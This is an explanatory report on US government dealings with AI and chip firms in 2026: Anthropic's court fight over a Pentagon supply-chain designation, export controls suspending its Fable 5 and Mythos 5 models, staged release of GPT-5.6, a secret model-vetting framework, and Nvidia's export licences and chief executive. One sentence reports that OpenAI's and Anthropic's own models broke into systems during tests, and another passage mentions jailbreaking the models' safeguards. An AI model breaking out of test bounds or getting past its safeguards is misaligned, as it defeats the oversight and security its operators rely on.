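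This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a potential saboteur, since the company had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government replied that changing its own supplier would not be enough, because Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed to offer ways to deal with it.

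The government also argued that judges should not second-guess security decisions. In April, when considering whether to suspend the designation, the D.C. Circuit's three judges, including Henderson, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Their September ruling treated balancing the risks from new technology as part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

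Judges know less than officials about weapons and military planning, and Lin agreed that officials deserve deference on security. But she thought a court could still check whether they had followed the law and given their real reasons. Some of her findings needed no military expertise. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Section 3252 required Hegseth to discuss the alternatives he had considered when he notified congressional committees, but he sent them identical letters that left this out. The committees did not ask for more information, so in this case Congress did little to check him.

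### Retaliation and advance notice

Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public campaigning on AI safety and that the government's actions harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the campaigning had caused those actions.

Katsas concluded from the timing that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies. Officials acted only after the refusal. Katsas also concluded that Hegseth's insults seldom provide a sound basis for judging whether an official act is lawful.

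Lin pointed out that Anthropic had held its two limits for as long as it had been campaigning, and that the Pentagon had accepted them for two years. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the disagreement reached the press. Trump and Hegseth then attacked the company's attitude and ideology. In his memorandum, Michael also gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

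The timing cannot show which act prompted the Pentagon's response, because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon publicly in the same few weeks. If Anthropic had signed, the Pentagon would probably have had little reason to break with it. But the refusal does not easily explain how harsh the response was. A customer that cannot agree on terms normally takes its business elsewhere, and banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic would not have given the Pentagon a better contract. Lin's explanation fits the wider bans better. The Pentagon's quick acceptance of OpenAI's limit on domestic surveillance also lends it some support, although that limit may be looser than Anthropic's.

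Lin also worried about where the government's position might lead. At a hearing she asked its lawyer whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not give a yes-or-no answer.

The courts also disagreed about notice. The D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that the Pentagon told Anthropic promptly after excluding it and then gave it a fair chance to object. Lin thought the company should have had that chance before it was excluded, because it could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it controlled installed models. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August, which held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

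Anthropic got less warning than a Chinese company would, which seems odd for an American firm, but § 4713 allows officials to delay notice in an emergency, and the country was at war. It is less clear that there was an emergency. The Pentagon kept using Claude for months, though even an urgent replacement takes time. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to reconcile with an emergency, because he still hoped to sign a new contract with Anthropic. The government later told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, and a new contract could not have removed that fear.

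Officials elsewhere in the government also seemed willing to trust Anthropic. In April, senior White House staff discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### Choosing another supplier and banning other firms' business

Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that it could choose any AI supplier, and her March injunction expressly allowed it to switch to another. The government's orders went much further than choosing a supplier, and their legal status depends on whose business they affected.

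| Measure | Whose business it affected | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon stops buying Claude | The Pentagon's own | Lawful through ordinary purchasing |
| No Claude in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Contractors' military work | Lin rejected it under § 3252; the D.C. Circuit upheld it under § 4713 |
| No Claude in any federal agency | Civilian agencies and their suppliers | Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried it out |
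| No dealings of any kind between military contractors and Anthropic | Contractors' private business | The government admitted that no statute allowed it, and Lin ruled it unlawful |

The ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic had the weakest security justification. A company that builds engines for the Air Force and uses Claude to answer customers' emails does not put Claude into a military system. The government's lawyers did not defend the ban, and argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally because he had no power to order it. But he never withdrew it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still enforce it quietly by giving no further contracts to companies that disobeyed. A contractor might never learn why it had lost a contract, which makes such pressure very hard to challenge in court.

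The orders had effects well beyond the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Several trade associations told Lin that their members faced cancelled contracts and had to rebuild products that contained Claude. They also feared that officials might treat them the same way without first making any findings. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) brought the industry's concerns to the D.C. Circuit as well.

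Anthropic estimated that if all the orders took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction had by then blocked most of the orders. The company's strong commercial growth since then shows that it could survive the narrower ban, but the wider ban was never fully tested.

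Even the narrower ban can affect more business than it legally covers. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor whose programmers use Claude on commercial projects may struggle to prove that none of that code has reached a military system, and may find it simpler to use another model everywhere. If many contractors do so, the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld will have some of the effect of the boycott that Lin struck down.

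Anthropic refused the clause officials wanted, and other companies saw what happened as a result. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the companies the Pentagon admitted to its classified networks in May. Some wanted the work anyway, and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms before the exclusion. Emails from the other companies' negotiations would be better evidence. The case for intimidation would be much stronger if they showed that a company had asked for limits in January and dropped them after 27 February.

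### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nobody had shown hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the related argument that American companies now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

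The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and federal appeals courts grant few such petitions.

If the full court adopted Henderson's view, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it would have to use ordinary purchasing rules to keep the model out of its contractors' work. If the court declines to rehear the case, the majority's reading of § 4713 will remain in force. No other appeals court can review these exclusions, so only the Supreme Court or Congress could then narrow the defence secretary's power to make them.

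## White House influence over who may use new frontier models

The supply-chain designation limits what the Pentagon and its contractors can use. In June 2026, officials used a different security power to restrict everyone else's access to two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its newest model only to customers that officials had approved.

Officials mainly feared hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it. The administration, which had begun by cutting AI regulation, was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was also drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the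 Pentagon's designation.

### The June order and memorandum

President Trump signed an executive order on the subject, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He had almost signed a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

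Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It requires agencies to protect their own networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and fix software flaws. Only one short section deals with the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a process, in consultation with several White House offices and the Commerce Department.

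Under that process, the director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer may also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public could wait a good deal longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

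All of this is voluntary on paper. The order rules out using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws, not a statute that would let him compel a developer to take part. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off a list of trusted partners could not sue under it.

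Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves. It binds the agencies and affects companies through their contracts. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

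Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with these policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers. The requirement to use several vendors should reduce lock-in. The termination rule gives officials more leverage over each vendor, especially because the memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct.

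The memorandum also tells agencies to help willing companies protect their models from theft, for example by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and securing data centres. One of the dangers it lists is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

### The directive against Anthropic

Neither document let officials stop a release, but officials soon used another law to do so. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos but meant for general use. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

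Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised concerns that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, and that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken this seriously. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had described only one narrow technique, and only verbally. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also do. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

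Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the letter contained no details of the government's concern, so customers could not judge whether the danger justified the disruption. Some of them worked in cyber defence, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the industry at losing models that were about to change how companies find and repair vulnerabilities.

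The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) why this stretched the existing rules. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

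Mayer Brown accepted that the risk from foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But there was no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, which may leave the court with little to decide.

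Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Among other things, they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had tested them all against one standard, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the directive, and who could decide to restore access. The questions were reasonable, given that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use the product.

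Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, when his second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Quartz (2026) reported that the list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". The following week the department lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

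### GPT-5.6 and the approval of customers

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before launch, but did not order it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

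Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such tight limits. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It had gone along with the request as the quickest way to a broad release. The administration agreed to a wider launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day.

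In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June. CNBC then reported that the government would also decide which organisations could use AI companies' most powerful models. Anthropic had chosen the users of its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar scheme called Daybreak. Both companies' user lists would now need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which summarised CNBC's report. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

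CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, and Quartz (2026) described the same report more cautiously, as a sign that the administration was "moving to" take control. The evidence for what happened in June is firmer, because Lutnick's letter had a list of approved organisations attached and OpenAI publicly confirmed its own restrictions.

| Model | What officials did | Who had access at first | How long the limits lasted |
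|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export-control directive | Nobody | Under three weeks |
| Mythos 5 | Export-control directive, then an approved list | Nobody, then roughly 100 companies and agencies | Under three weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Request before launch | About 20 companies | 13 days |

Whether a company can refuse depends on which method officials choose. Anthropic disputed its directive but had to obey. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company called its position voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, similarly told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the arrangement was a "soft compliance" system in which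 a company has no real room to refuse once the White House declares a model a security risk (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

The dates support this only in part. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, so it was already cooperating before the directive against Anthropic. The unexpected request for approval of each customer came after the directive. A clearer test would be a company refusing such a request and releasing its model anyway, but none seems to have done so.

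The Center for American Progress also saw a stark contradiction between the directive and Trump's promise, ten days earlier, not to create a licensing system. The two can legally coexist because the promise restricts only one section of the order and another section preserves agencies' existing powers, but in practice developers had little reason to rely on the promise.

### The unpublished framework

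Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and reviewed it at the White House on 4 August with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The public and much of the industry therefore did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

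Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, after the August meeting, that open-weight models are exempt, at least for now. The exemption spares many smaller developers a review that might delay their releases. But if an open-weight model became as good at hacking as Mythos, the exemption would cover it, even though officials cannot choose who uses such models and they are the hardest kind to recall.

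Part of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. But Trump's order classified only the testing process. It did not require officials to hide how they pick trusted partners, how long a review may last, or how a company can challenge a decision. A company with a complaint might not know where to take it. Yicai also reported that no single department was in charge, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and Lutnick led the work jointly.

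Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Around the time of the meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats asked for details of what they called the administration's "unpredictable approach". Their letter, which Fortune (2026) described, cited the directive against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. The senators wanted Congress and the administration to agree on public rules. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported similar complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

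A coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right wrote to the White House in September, mainly concerned about competition. The groups argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs and leaves everyone else uninformed, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft in late July and submitted edits. Smaller and open-source companies were largely left out, though Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August meeting, and a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" partners than the three labs.

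The advantage is probably modest so far. A lab that has read the framework can plan its release dates and design its safeguards around what officials want, while other labs must guess. The advantage matters less for many of the companies that officials left out, because open-weight models are exempt. It would matter most to a new company with a powerful closed model, which would face the same review as OpenAI without having helped to write the rules.

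The administration has been more open about a later set of promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the end of September, after a meeting with Trump. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it focused on independent audits and internal controls. It leaves the companies responsible for regulating themselves, so it does little to clarify when the government may restrict a model.

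### Security benefits and the power to choose users

Releasing some models in stages makes sense for security reasons. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need time to write and install a patch. If banks, power companies and software makers get the model first, they can fix the worst flaws before criminals find them. Models can also be dangerous without deliberate misuse, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models during tests had shown.

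Officials also know things a lab does not, such as which foreign agencies are looking for a particular weakness. A lab that picks its own trusted partners is exercising centralised control too. Anthropic and OpenAI had been deciding privately who could use their cyber models, and both had commercial reasons to favour large customers.

The benefit depends on who is on the list and how quickly they act. A head start for 20 large companies does little for a small hospital that runs old software. Trump's order accounted for this by directing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The best evidence of whether staged access works would be figures on how many of these organisations received access and how many flaws they repaired before the general release.

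Staged access is less useful against theft. Having fewer customers gives rivals fewer chances to distil a model from its answers, but a spy who steals the parameters from a lab's servers does not need to be a customer. The security help in the June memorandum addresses that danger more directly. Foreign rivals may also catch up without stealing anything. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called this "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race by bogging itself down. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that he had also objected to the restrictions in June. His argument is strongest against long delays, because a two-week head start does a developer little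 harm and may still be enough to repair the most dangerous flaws.

These short delays also limited what the chosen users gained, because two weeks with a better model is unlikely to give a company a lasting lead. Several months might, particularly if the same companies were chosen every time and built products on each new model before their competitors could use it.

Critics worry more about officials' power to choose. The Center for American Progress pointed out that, with no public rules, an administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democrats, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The British defence think tank RUSI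 argued more broadly in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about access were quietly moving out of open politics.

So far the record does not show that officials favoured any company. They restricted both OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, and Anthropic, which was suing it. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after launch. The difference might reflect different risks or different relations with the White House, and published criteria would make it possible to tell which.

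### Amodei's plan and the leaked bill

Most of these problems come from acting without a specific law, and Anthropic has asked for one. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out what such a law might contain. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei does not want a general pause.

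In some ways this goes further than anything the White House has done, since it would apply to training as well as release. It would also be easier to contest, because developers would know their duties in advance and Congress could change them if officials went too far.

A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was more cautious. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, although Yicai had reported in August that Anthropic opposed doing so unless Congress passed something at least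 as strong. Anthropic said that the bill's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The advocates have a point about the court test. By the time the government can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent one, and the lab will often hold the evidence. Evaluators without a licence might also be inexperienced or too close to the companies that pay them. But a demanding test protects companies from a hostile administration. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, the June directive would almost certainly have failed that test. One compromise would let officials block a model briefly on weaker evidence and require them to persuade a judge soon afterwards. The Center for American Progress proposed something similar, a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

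Sacks attacked Amodei's November plan from the opposite direction, calling it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). This means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by adding costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. In September, he had already portrayed alarm about AI as a political ploy, suggesting that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). Others were also unenthusiastic, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

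The charge deserves some weight, because a company that already employs large safety teams can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a newcomer can. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) wanted AI regulated but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. But a compulsory wait between models would burden the leading labs most, and the plan targets frontier labs rather than every start-up. Sacks's objection also applies at least as well to the existing arrangement, in which the three leading labs edited rules that their smaller competitors were not allowed to read.

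A bill can be too weak for safety advocates and still favour big companies if it mostly requires what those companies already do. The effect would depend especially on the size of model at which the duties begin, who pays for the testing, and whether officials or the labs choose the evaluators. Congress would also have to settle how the new law relates to export controls. If Lutnick's successors could still restrict a model by letter, officials who found the court test too demanding could easily avoid it.

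## Nvidia: government customers, export licences and the return of its chief executive

The Commerce Department has had a say in who may buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022, whereas it restricted Anthropic's models for less than three weeks in June 2026. Officials therefore have much steadier control over Nvidia than over any model developer. The government is also one of Nvidia's customers, and in November 2026 the president and vice president took part in deciding who should run the company.

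### Chips, models and secure data centres

Federal agencies often get Nvidia's products through other companies. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. An agency then rents computing time or buys software that runs on the chips.

In August 2026 Nvidia and Amazon Web Services announced a group of data centres for the US government, which they call "AI factories". According to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026), the companies plan to install 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, on secure Amazon infrastructure. The sites will handle secret data, because they are for agencies that work at Impact Level 6 and above.

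Amazon also plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs to its worldwide network in 2027 and 2028. The government's 100,000 equal five per cent of that, and Amazon is just one of Nvidia's large customers. Nvidia could probably cope with losing the federal sites fairly easily, but the agencies would struggle to find 100,000 comparable chips elsewhere.

Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium, might give agencies an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. But under the same agreement, Amazon will use Nvidia's technology to link Trainium chips and GPUs in shared racks, so an agency that moved its work to Trainium in one of those racks would still depend on Nvidia for part of the system.

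Nvidia also supplies software. In October 2025 it announced that Palantir would build Nvidia's data-processing libraries and Nemotron open-weight models into the core of Palantir's platform, and that Nvidia's standard design for government data centres would support the platform (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia wrote those libraries for its own chips, so a customer that builds a workflow around them cannot simply move that workflow to AMD chips.

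Palantir has since begun offering customised Nemotron models to US agencies for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to unsecured networks. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains that agencies can train the models on their own data and own the results outright, including the trained parameters. No supplier could withdraw such a model, but the agency would still need chips and a platform, which in this arrangement come from Nvidia and Palantir. Nvidia can afford to give its models away because they increase demand for its hardware.

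In May 2026 Nvidia agreed to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, which gave it another route into government. It already led the AI chip market for reasons that had little to do with defence. Estimates in 2025 commonly put its share of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, at 80 per cent or more. These estimates usually leave out most of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, so they somewhat overstate how much the largest cloud companies depend on Nvidia.

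Nvidia's annual reports have traditionally divided revenue by market, such as data centres and gaming, without giving a figure for government customers. Even the company might struggle to calculate one, because a cloud provider can use the same chips to serve both banks and federal agencies.

### How export licences work

Exporters must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send controlled chips to restricted countries. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They can also change the list of controlled chips and countries without a new law. Together, these powers in effect let officials choose many of Nvidia's foreign customers.

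In the summer of 2025 the administration agreed to license sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, and sought 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which left the legal basis of the first demand in doubt. The demands also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales, and they weakened the security argument for the controls, since a payment to Washington does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

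Senator Elizabeth Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks said in November 2026 that Nvidia had reportedly won approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, some to companies with military ties. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) quotes their statement, which also accused Nvidia of trying to influence the debate over export controls.

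### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they are not allowed to buy. Previously, a Chinese developer could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

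The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because officials fear that middlemen there will divert them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company can qualify for an exclusion from this requirement, but the exporter must report the sale. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the restrictions were likely to hurt Chinese companies that train their models in the region.

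The exclusion for American companies makes sense for security, because US officials can investigate and punish them more easily than foreign ones. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. Amazon could equip a data centre in Thailand without a licence if it met the conditions, while a Thai competitor would have to apply for one and might be refused. If licences for local companies take months, Asian customers will have more reason to rent from the few American companies that already dominate cloud computing.

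The rule also requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips if the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, and it gives factories fewer ways to show otherwise. This should make it harder for Chinese companies to order chips through front companies. It may also hinder legitimate new designers, which are less likely than Nvidia or AMD to have that status.

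BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual because export controls are the bureau's own job. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports of Nvidia's chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing them to China. Mascaro and Jalonick described Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as having close ties with Nvidia, and the announcement's wording suggests that other officials had taken the decision away from him. Close ties to the head of one department may therefore not be enough for a company to get its way in the White House.

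Licences also control less than they appear to. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers, and said the final users were "not my customers". He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

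Nvidia has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to verify a chip's identity and location, though Huang warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. Their reluctance would be understandable, because officials lose most of their influence over a chip once it is exported, and a tool that keeps reporting its location could restore some of that influence.

### Huang's resignation and return

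Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it for more than 30 years.

The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and chose the investor Harvey Jones as its first chairman. On 17 November Huang offered to come back. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Jones replied the same day that the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later the directors unanimously reinstated him.

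President Trump had said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned. Over the following weekend he wrote on social media that rehiring Huang would be best for both Nvidia and the country, Chan and Ortutay reported. He later said he had spoken to the board directly and "convinced them". On the day of the decision he told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

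Nvidia described the government's part more cautiously. It said the board had met Huang several times and was satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. It said the board was also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no national security risk.

Accounts of Vice President JD Vance's role also differ. Huang told senators that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. But *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026) reported that, according to Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, Huang had privately told House members that Vance urged the board to reinstate him. An offer of information leaves directors freer to decide than a request from the vice president, but a board whose company needs export licences might not see much difference in practice.

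The directors also had commercial reasons to change their minds. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Nvidia's market value fell more than $2.5 trillion from its peak during the scandal, and that the shares rose more than 30 per cent on the day Huang returned. A petition for his return gained over 180,000 signatures. Its supporters included Elon Musk, whose SpaceX also supplies AI to the Pentagon. Some people doubted that Kress had the technical knowledge to replace him.

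These pressures alone may well have been enough. Any board would think hard about a decision that had coincided with a loss of that size. The government's campaign, the petition and a steep fall in world markets on 20 November also all came within a few days. Trump, moreover, had reason to exaggerate his influence once the shares had soared.

But the government, unlike investors and petitioners, could reassure the directors about the suspicion of espionage, which was one of the main obstacles to Huang's return. The directors could hardly judge for themselves what American intelligence agencies knew. They had set up a committee of independent directors to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, but they accepted the officials' assurance before that investigation had finished.

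The reassurance came from an administration whose president openly wanted a particular answer. Earlier in November, Trump had said that the FBI was investigating. By 23 November, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), he was saying that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct and no security risk in Huang's return. Those are separate findings, since a foreign service can target someone who has broken no law. The officials may have had good grounds for both findings, but they did not publish those grounds.

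### The Defense Production Act report

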